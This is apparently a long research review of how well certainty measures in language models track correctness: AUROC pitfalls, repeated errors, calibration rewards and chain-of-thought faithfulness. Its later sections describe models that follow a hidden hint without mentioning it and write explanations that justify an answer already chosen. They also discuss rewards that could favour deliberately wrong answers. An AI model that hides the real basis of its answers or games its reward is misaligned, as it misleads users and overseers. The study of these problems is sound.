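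*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive each step in a chain of thought sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The estimates were based on token probabilities, the model's internal state and repeated attempts at the same step. Reasoning training alone did not improve the match, and most of the prompts that had helped ordinary models did not improve it either.

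The three estimates often differed for the same reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, average confidence was 0.91 based on token probabilities and 0.73 based on repeated attempts. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers scaled the token-based score, which they divided by 8 and capped at 1. A mismatch between wording and internal confidence is therefore hard to interpret if only one estimate shows it.

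Accuracy is easier to define, and the wording did not follow it closely either. The same DeepSeek model got 64% of problems right on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories, and 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but its reasoning had average decisiveness scores of 0.67 and 0.68, respectively.

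## Does certainty track the answer or the difficulty of the question?

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times, and all ten responses have a certainty score of 1. It gets the second right only once, and all ten responses score 0. Zhou and colleagues use this example to show that a score can have an AUROC of 0.9 and still be useless for finding the right answer to either question. The ten correct and ten wrong responses form 100 pairs:

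| Correct response from | Wrong response from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Question 2 | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct response |
| Question 1 | Question 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Question 2 | Question 2 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Question 2 | Question 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong response |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9. But every pair of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question is a tie, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5. The score only reflects that the first question is easier for the model.

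The claim that correct answers have more certain explanations can mean two things. A model may be more certain on questions it usually gets right, or it may be more certain on its successful attempts at a given question than on its failed ones.

### Two measures and four scores

To measure the second relation, Zhou and colleagues calculate the within-question AUROC for every question that has both correct and wrong responses, then average over those questions. To measure the first, they take pairs of questions on which the model has different accuracy, and count how often the question with higher accuracy also has higher average certainty. This cross-question index is

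$$C=\Pr(\bar S_q>\bar S_{q'}\mid r_q>r_{q'})+\tfrac12\Pr(\bar S_q=\bar S_{q'}\mid r_q>r_{q'})$$

where S̄ is the average certainty of the responses to a question and r is the share of them that are correct. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, which is what the score in the example achieves. "Difficulty" here means difficulty for the model being tested.

They compare four token-level scores. Each uses the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at a position, from p₀ (the highest) to p₁₉, and averages the result over the response:

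- **Maximum log probability** is log p₀.
- **Negative entropy** is the sum of p log p over the 20 tokens.
- **Self-certainty** is the average of −log p over the 20 tokens. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed the original version for choosing the best of several responses.
- **Logit gap** is log p₀ − log p₁₉.

The first two measures depend almost entirely on the most likely tokens, while self-certainty and logit gap also depend heavily on the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Suppose a model working on the peach problem gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the minus sign almost 0.1. The maximum log probability is −0.11 regardless of the other tokens' probabilities. But the logit gap is 13.7 if the twentieth most likely token has a probability of one in a million, and 20.6 if it has a probability of one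 in a billion.

None of the four scores depends on which token the software actually draws.

### Results on five models

Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 and on 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question 512 times. These are averages over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark:

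| Score | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index | Same-question pairs | Different-question pairs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Maximum log probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

The cross-question index was higher than the within-question AUROC for every combination of model, benchmark and score. But the index ranks questions and the AUROC ranks responses, so the last three columns give a more direct comparison, using pairs of one correct and one wrong response. With the logit gap, the correct response scored higher in 58.3% of pairs from the same question and 80.1% of pairs from different questions, counting ties as half.

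The pooled AUROC is almost the same as the AUROC for pairs from different questions because those pairs make up 99.05% of the total. On a benchmark of 30 equally hard questions, only one pair in 30 would come from the same question. If the logit gap had ranked answers to the same question no better than chance, its pooled AUROC would have fallen only from 0.799 to about 0.798.

Within questions, the results depended on the model and the score. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen3-8B, maximum log probability was no better than guessing (0.493), so the useful information seems to have been in the probabilities of the unlikely tokens.

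Part of the cross-question advantage comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which the within-question AUROC excludes. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 865 of 1,290 model-question pairs with both right and wrong answers. The cross-question index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. This was still 0.05 above the within-question AUROC, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance. For negative entropy and maximum log probability, the difference was about 0.08 and the interval excluded zero.

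On questions that a model sometimes gets right, then, the logit gap may not be much better at ranking questions than at ranking responses. But people also ask models questions that are very easy or impossible for them, so 0.740 is the more relevant figure for predicting which questions a model is likely to fail.

### Where in a response the information is

The responses averaged about 10,000 tokens. Scoring only the first 1,000 tokens gave a cross-question index of 0.723, almost as high as for the whole response, but a within-question AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. The opening of a response therefore indicates how hard the model finds the question, but not whether this attempt will succeed. Many attempts probably haven't gone wrong by that point.

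Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens raised the within-question AUROC slightly, from 0.615 to 0.626. The AUROC was still 0.628 after Zhou and colleagues removed the answer itself, so it didn't just reflect certainty about the final answer. The effect varied by model. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.529 to 0.584 for GPT-OSS-20B but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.533 for the larger Gemma model.

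### What one answer per question can show

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same question. If a study grades only one answer per question, it has no such pairs, so λ is zero. Its AUROC, however high, then cannot show whether the score tracks the answer or only the difficulty of the question.

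Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems was correct. The prediction used none of the solution's text, only the share of R1's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. The AUROC was 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems, but its average within-question AUROC was 0.496 on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. Although the method uses internal states rather than explanations, the same weighted average applies to any score.

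The original study, by Tanneru and colleagues, compared correct and wrong answers to different questions, so its positive differences could arise entirely because GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT explained easy questions more consistently. Some later measures can't distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question, even with many samples. For example, the cross-contextual consistency of Wu and colleagues gives each question a single value, so all answers to a question tie and the within-question AUROC is 0.5 by definition.

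Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, directly tested whether agreement reflects difficulty. They gave models seven versions of each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems, including rephrasings, changes of layout and a Chinese translation. They measured how often a model's answers disagreed with one another, and correlated this with the number of other models that got the original problem wrong. The rank correlation was 0.53 on one set of problems and 0.56 on the other, and it averaged 0.49 among problems that the model itself had answered correctly. Token entropy correlated much more weakly with difficulty, at 0.24 and 0.26 overall and 0.14 among correctly answered problems.

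In two of their examples with Qwen3-8B, agreement reflected the difficulty of the problem but can mislead someone who is judging the original answer. The model correctly solved a problem about a complex number that three quarters of the models failed. On the seven new versions, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no readable answer twice, so only 4 of the 21 pairs of answers agreed. On an easier problem, which seven of eight models got right, Qwen3-8B got the original wrong but all seven new versions right, so agreement was perfect.

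Solution length correlated with difficulty about as strongly as disagreement did (0.57 and 0.49, respectively). A certainty score that only reflects difficulty may therefore add little information beyond a token count.

Pooling several benchmarks adds a further problem, because some are harder than others. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. One score can be better than another on every benchmark but worse on the pooled data.

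Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by grading many answers to each question, or by checking whether adding a certainty score improves a prediction made from the question alone. Bulut tried the second approach with two small models. A prediction based on the model's identity and the problem's difficulty rating, topic and wording had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens of the response raised it to 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17. The test had too few problems to rule out a useful gain.

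### Telling apart answers to the same question

A well-calibrated score may not help in choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question is scored 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, their AUROC is also 0.95. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so the scores can't help pick the right one.

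They then tested four real scores on nine open models and four benchmarks, with 30 responses per question. They used each score to weight the responses in a vote on the final answer. The last column below gives the reduction in responses when a weighted vote of ten replaces an unweighted vote that performs equally well.

| Score | Calibration error | Same-question pairs ranked correctly | Responses saved |
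|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues rescaled all the scores before measuring calibration, and a score with only two values is easy to calibrate by rescaling. The first and last rows use the same kind of request, but the last row uses the model's probability for "1" instead of the digit it writes, so it preserves small differences in confidence.

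The best score ranked only 62.3% of pairs correctly, yet voting with it over ten responses worked as well as voting without it over 18.6. A weak signal can be useful in a vote because it affects every response.

There is also some evidence that these differences in confidence reflect the quality of the reasoning. Taubenfeld and colleagues had two doctoral students read 90 responses without knowing the model's confidence or whether the answer was right. The students found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. The responses came only from questions on which weighted and unweighted voting disagreed, so the contrast may be smaller on ordinary questions.

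Token-level certainty can also be higher for wrong answers than for correct answers to the same question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* reports within-question AUROCs for self-certainty ranging from 0.318 to 0.664 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Eight are below 0.5, including all four for Ministral3-14B. When that model answered the same question several times, its wrong responses usually had higher self-certainty than its correct ones.

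The paper's own check, in which the model rewrites the last quarter of an explanation, gave more consistent results. On a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached the same answer again for 66.0% of correct responses and 22.3% of wrong ones. Treating a repeated answer as a yes-or-no sign of correctness gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.660 − 0.223)/2 = 0.72. Correct answers were repeated more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. These are averages within questions, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gaps.

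This can let a correct answer win the vote even when it is in the minority. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the model gives the correct one in a share π of its attempts, and a response gets a vote only if the rewritten version agrees with it. In the long run, the correct answer wins if 0.660π is greater than 0.223(1 − π), or when π is above about 25%. In an unweighted vote, π would have to be above 50%.

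### Is it reasoning or fluency?

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, examined what token-level certainty reflects when it helps to choose an answer. For each question, they sampled ten responses from an open model and picked the one with the highest certainty score. They then disrupted the scoring by shuffling the steps of the explanation, scoring each step without the earlier ones, or using a much smaller model to calculate the scores. If certainty reflected whether each step follows from the last, these changes should have made the choices much worse.

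Kim and Kim report an average accuracy loss of less than 1%, but the accuracies in their main tables imply average losses of about 0.5 percentage points for shuffling, 1.5 for hiding the earlier steps and 3.5 for the smaller model. Some individual losses were large. For example, using the smaller model to score Qwen3-8B's responses on GPQA-Diamond cut accuracy from 52.0% to 32.8%. The tables are also inconsistent, with average accuracy on GSM8K at about 33% in one and 90% in another, so none of these figures is very reliable.

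A more basic weakness of the test is that disrupting a score can't reduce accuracy much if the score wasn't helping. With Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA-Diamond, choosing the most certain response gave 21.7% accuracy, less than the 23.9% from choosing at random. Shuffling the steps raised accuracy to 27.8%. These results are consistent with token-level certainty mostly reflecting fluent wording, but also with the score containing very little information of any kind.

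Some scores based on token probabilities seem to help in choosing between responses. *PiCSAR* (2026) combines the probability of the reasoning with that of the final answer, and reports gains of 11.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.81 on AIME 2025 from choosing responses this way. Its score depends on the tokens the model wrote, unlike the four scores that Zhou and colleagues compared.

### Which uses need which information?

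A score that reflects only difficulty can help someone choose which answers to check, because wrong answers are more common on hard questions. Difficulty is also useful for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model, but sending the hardest ones isn't always best. When Bao and colleagues divided questions into four levels of difficulty, a stronger model raised accuracy more on the second-hardest level (from 23% to 69%) than on the hardest (from 0% to 33%). On the easiest level, it did slightly worse than the weaker models.

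They therefore sent only questions with moderate agreement to the stronger model. In one of four tests, this gave 76.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for sending questions at random. In the other three, the gain over the best alternative was less than one point.

Certainty can help choose among several answers to one question only if it distinguishes correct from wrong answers to that same question. The same is true of training that rewards a model for its more certain attempts at a question. Rewarding self-certainty in a model like Ministral3-14B would tend to reinforce wrong answers.

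The correct answer may lose a score-weighted vote even when every correct response to a question scores higher than every wrong one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four responses with the same wrong answer, each scoring 1, and one correct response scoring 2. The wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

Their sampling method uses both kinds of information. It keeps generating responses to a question until 32 have a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 in total. Questions that are hard for the model therefore tend to get more attempts. The method then ranks the responses by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens and uses the ranks as votes, so the least certain response gets one vote, the next gets two, and so on.

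| Number of responses | Vote | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Unweighted | 78.71% | 100% |
| 32 | Unweighted | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| 32 to 256, depending on early certainty | Unweighted | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| 32 to 256, depending on early certainty | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method was more accurate than an unweighted vote over 256 responses and used 82.4% fewer tokens. But most of that reduction has little to do with certainty, because an unweighted vote over 32 responses was nearly as accurate as one over 256. Giving hard questions more attempts improved accuracy by only 0.17 points over the 32-response vote and used about 40% more tokens. Extra attempts don't help an unweighted vote if the model's most common answer is wrong.

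Weighting the votes added 1.10 points without using more tokens. So although certainty was better for ranking questions than for ranking responses to the same question, most of the gain in accuracy came from differences in certainty between those responses. A weighted vote over a fixed 32 responses might have done nearly as well with fewer tokens, but the comparison does not include one.

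## Why are some wrong answers explained with certainty?

A model can make the same mistake almost every time it answers a particular question. Its explanations then agree with each other as closely as correct ones would, so the error cannot be detected from their agreement.

### Agreement measures how common an explanation is

If each new run follows line of reasoning k with probability p_k, and two explanations agree when they follow the same line, then an explanation that follows line k agrees, on average, with a share p_k of the others, whether or not it is correct. This simplification ignores partial matches, which the original study's formula counts.

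If the correct line has probability p and n wrong lines split the rest evenly, a correct explanation has an average agreement of p and a wrong one has (1 − p)/n. The correct explanation scores higher when

$$p>\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With one wrong line, p has to be above 1/2, but with four it only has to be above 1/5. Wrong attempts tend to differ from one another, as Xiao and colleagues assume in their consistency hypothesis, so agreement usually favours correct answers. But it favours the wrong answer if one mistake is more likely than the correct reasoning. A model that gave the minus sign a probability of 0.8 in the peach problem would subtract in four runs out of five, and those four would agree.

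A hypothetical benchmark has two kinds of question. On 80% of the questions, the correct line has a probability of 0.8 and two wrong lines have 0.1 each. On the other 20%, which are misleading, one wrong line has a probability of 0.8 and the correct line has 0.2.

| Questions | Line of reasoning | Share of all answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct | 64% | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Wrong (two lines) | 16% | 0.1 |
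| Misleading | Correct | 4% | 0.2 |
| Misleading | Wrong | 16% | 0.8 |

Average agreement is (0.64 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2)/0.68 = 0.76 for correct answers and (0.16 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.8)/0.32 = 0.45 for wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.74. A study of this benchmark would rightly report that correct answers have more certain explanations.

Yet half of the errors have an agreement of 0.8, as high as the best correct answers. Discarding every answer with lower agreement raises accuracy from 68% to 80%, but no threshold can separate the remaining errors from correct answers with the same score. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.8 more precise. The score is still well calibrated at 0.8, since 80% of the answers with that agreement are correct.

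### How often do models repeat a mistake?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's wrong answer at temperature 0 a self-consistent error if 15 new samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Compared with smaller models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Checking whether samples agree would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

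The counts depend on the temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a wrong answer depends on one token with a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. All 15 samples would then repeat the error 21% of the time. At 0.5, the token's probability rises to about 0.99, and all 15 would repeat the error 83% of the time. Some of these errors would therefore have varied between samples at the default temperature of 1.

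Tan and colleagues also tested how well several scores distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and both sets of questions:

| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meanings in ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

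The first row is largely true by definition, because the researchers selected errors that don't vary. The other two rows are more informative. Models also tended to give their repeated errors high token probabilities and to rate them as true. Switching to a different certainty score therefore recovers only part of the loss.

On harder questions, models can very often repeat the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though they had written their own prompts. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate.

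Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Others may reflect the order of the options. When the researcher shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of them, so part of its agreement was on a letter rather than on the content of the option.

A small follow-up with ten samples per question found the same problem in newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was slightly more accurate overall, was wrong on 20% of the questions where its agreement was high.

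It is less clear how often different models share their repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that on the 15 questions GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as expected by chance. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first includes questions that Llama answered correctly.

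### Reasoning can make a wrong answer more certain

Suppose a model that answers directly gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and a wrong option 0.3. When it reasons first, 70% of its chains of thought support the correct option and 30% the wrong one, and after each chain the model gives the supported option a probability of 0.99. The model gives each answer about as often as before. But when it answers wrongly, the probability of its answer has risen from 0.3 to 0.99, whereas when it answers correctly, the rise is only from 0.7 to 0.99.

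Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They compared direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for correct ones. This narrowed the gap, but correct answers generally still had higher probabilities.

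Reasoning also changes some answers, so Fu and colleagues looked separately at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is the same by definition, but calibration error rose with reasoning for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. On the full test, GPT-4o's calibration error fell slightly because reasoning made it more accurate.

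Reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tests two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters are identical in both modes. Each model answered every question eight times. The measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a question are the same. If the wrong answers to the peach problem were 6, 6, 6, 11 and 17, three of the ten pairs would match and the score would be 0.3.

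Turning on reasoning raised this score in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. The results were similar when the comparison included only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, so the increase didn't arise just because the questions left unsolved with reasoning are harder.

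Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. Users of the reasoning mode therefore see fewer errors, but repeating a question is less likely to expose any given error. In both models, ranking answers by agreement worked slightly less well with reasoning on.

The paper also combined six certainty scores in one formula. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer made the formula rate the answer as more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but less likely with reasoning on. This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because a score can get a negative weight merely by overlapping with the other scores. The sign of the weight did not change for the 32-billion-parameter model.

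### Confidence in the model's own answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied where inside a model overstated confidence originates. They asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions, then asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have answered correctly, and measured how this changed the model's internal preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

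For some errors, inserting the correct answer sharply lowered that preference. The researchers traced the change to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, and found largely the same components on three sets of questions. But the model's confidence might have dropped because the new answer was true, or only because it wasn't the answer the model would have given.

To distinguish these, Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model with other substitutes. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table gives the substitutes for this question and the average change over the questions tested.

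| Inserted answer | Relation to the truth | Change in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Politician | Correct | −8.50 |
| Political leader | Correct, different wording | −8.24 |
| Priest | Wrong, but also an occupation | −7.71 |
| Board game | Wrong and unrelated, similar length | −8.68 |

Replacing "architect" with a second wrong answer lowered confidence nearly as much as replacing it with the correct one, and the researchers found largely the same components both times. In these cases, the model's high confidence depended on its commitment to "architect" and hardly at all on whether the replacement was true.

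This does not apply to every error. The researchers selected errors where inserting the truth lowered confidence. For other errors, it raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So stated confidence may respond to the truth on some questions.

Suppressing the signal from the original ten components reduced one model's calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11. However, lower confidence on every answer could produce this drop without the model distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones any better.

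Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a related pattern in larger models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, both in four models without reasoning and in four reasoning models. In the models without reasoning, the median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when they chose from ten confidence levels, but the difference was only 0.02 for the probability of the chosen option.

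The difference alone doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides evidence about the answer. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence will be a very good predictor of which answers it withholds, even if that confidence reflects only evidence about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness at close to chance.

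### Training can weaken the relation

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's expected reward on a question is then the total probability of its correct responses. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same expected reward as a single correct response, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they argue that the optimum puts all the probability on one. But the reward does nothing to keep responses varied, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that in practice such training can concentrate most of the probability on one output.

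This certainty is justified on questions the model has learned to answer, but the model may be just as certain when it gets a new question wrong. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but by less, so the model became more overconfident.

Some methods train a model without an answer key. One such method samples several answers to a question, treats the most common as correct and rewards responses that agree with it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this training drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

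In the invented benchmark above, the most common answer is correct on ordinary questions and wrong on misleading ones. If training continued until the model always gave the most common answer to each question, accuracy would rise from 68% to 80%. But every answer would have an agreement of 1, including the 20% that are wrong. The AUROC would fall from 0.74 to 0.5, meaning that agreement would no longer help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

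Real training can go worse than this, because all questions share the same parameters, so learning a wrong answer to one question can make answers to others worse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The share of correct majority answers was already falling before this decline. Removing the wrong ones from training kept performance stable, which is good evidence that they caused the decline. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on difficult benchmarks, where a model has the most to learn.

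Rewarding token-level certainty directly has given mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used self-certainty as the reward, and training collapsed even for a mathematics-specialised model that had remained stable with majority voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training on self-certainty was stable but brought little improvement, while rewarding low entropy or high probability led to collapse when each question had 16 or more samples.

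A wrong majority answer doesn't necessarily do lasting harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the effect depends on whether the errors in the reward have something in common across a batch of questions. Unrelated errors can largely cancel out because they push the model in different directions, but a shared error pushes it the same way each time.

### Training can also strengthen it

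In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions and state its confidence. They compared the ordinary reward for correctness with one that also penalises the squared error of the stated confidence. The second reward is equivalent to the one Guo and colleagues used for stated confidence. They trained one version of the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics.

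| Test | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

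With the ordinary reward, calibration error fell because accuracy rose, but stated confidence became no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Adding the confidence term made stated confidence clearly informative with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit carried over to six sets of questions that the HotpotQA model had not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary reward. Calibration error on those sets was still 0.21, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

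The ordinary reward left some useful information in the model. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of its final answer had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence was at chance level, with an AUROC of 0.50. On mathematics, token probability did little better than guessing.

The squared penalty keeps a reward for calibration from encouraging deliberately wrong answers, which are perfectly calibrated if the model states 0% confidence. If an answer has a probability q of being correct and the model states q, the expected reward is q², so an answer more likely to be correct always earns more on average. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty would not have this property. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

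The squared penalty may still reduce accuracy somewhat in practice. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024 was noticeably lower than with ordinary training. When they instead rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks matched that of ordinary training, and calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains another difficulty, which is that a model can learn only from the confidence levels it states. If a model states 95% confidence in every response to a question, a correct response gets a reward of 0.9975 and a wrong one gets −0.9025. The usual training method subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. This produces the same training signal as rewards of 1 and 0, so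 the confidence term has no effect.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence score. Because this score varies continuously, training can adjust it directly, without first needing the model to state a different number. Accuracy and calibration both improved in tests on mathematics and computer code.

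## Does a certain explanation show how the model reached its answer?

An explanation can be certain, lead to a correct answer or be faithful, and it can do any one of these without the other two. Suppose a user adds "I think the answer is 6" to the peach problem. In every run, the model writes without hedging that "fewer" means subtraction and that 17 − 11 = 6. It never mentions the user's remark, although it would have answered 28 without it. This explanation is certain, but it is unfaithful and its answer is wrong. Now suppose the model would have answered 6, but the user suggests 28. The model may then answer 28 and give hedged reasons that differ from run to run and leave out the suggestion. The answer is correct, but the explanation is neither certain nor faithful. In a third case, the model may actually subtract 11 from 17 and write this down with a "maybe", while in other runs it adds.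 That explanation is faithful, but it is uncertain and its answer is wrong.

Checking whether explanations agree across runs can't reveal the first case, because the user's remark is in the prompt each time. A hidden influence that acts on every run makes the explanations more alike.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected real examples of the second kind of influence. When a model got a mathematics problem wrong, they asked again with a hint at the correct answer. They kept the response if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, which gave them 185 explanations from Llama 3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen2.5-7B. In their printed example, Llama derives the hinted answer in steps that look sound. But each comparison used only one run without the hint and one with it. When the models tried these problems again without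 the hint, they solved 59% of them, so some of the switches were probably due to chance and some of the explanations were probably genuine.

### The original study's two tests

Tanneru and colleagues also reported that more certain explanations are more faithful. They used a different faithfulness test for each kind of explanation.

For lists of important words, they replaced the listed words with synonyms and checked whether the new list changed to match. If "peaches" topped the original list and was replaced with "fruits", then "fruits" should top the new one. They scored the match with the same rank-agreement formula they used for certainty. Sample probing had already measured how stable the lists were under rewording, so the two scores measure nearly the same thing, and a correlation between them is unsurprising. A model that always listed the first three nouns would do well on both,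 even if those words had no influence on its answer.

For chains of thought, they used early answering, a test that Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023. The researcher cuts the explanation off after each step, asks the model for an answer, and counts how often that answer matches the final one. The explanation counts as more faithful when there are few matches, because this suggests that the later steps mattered. Many matches suggest that the model had its answer early and wrote the rest to justify it.

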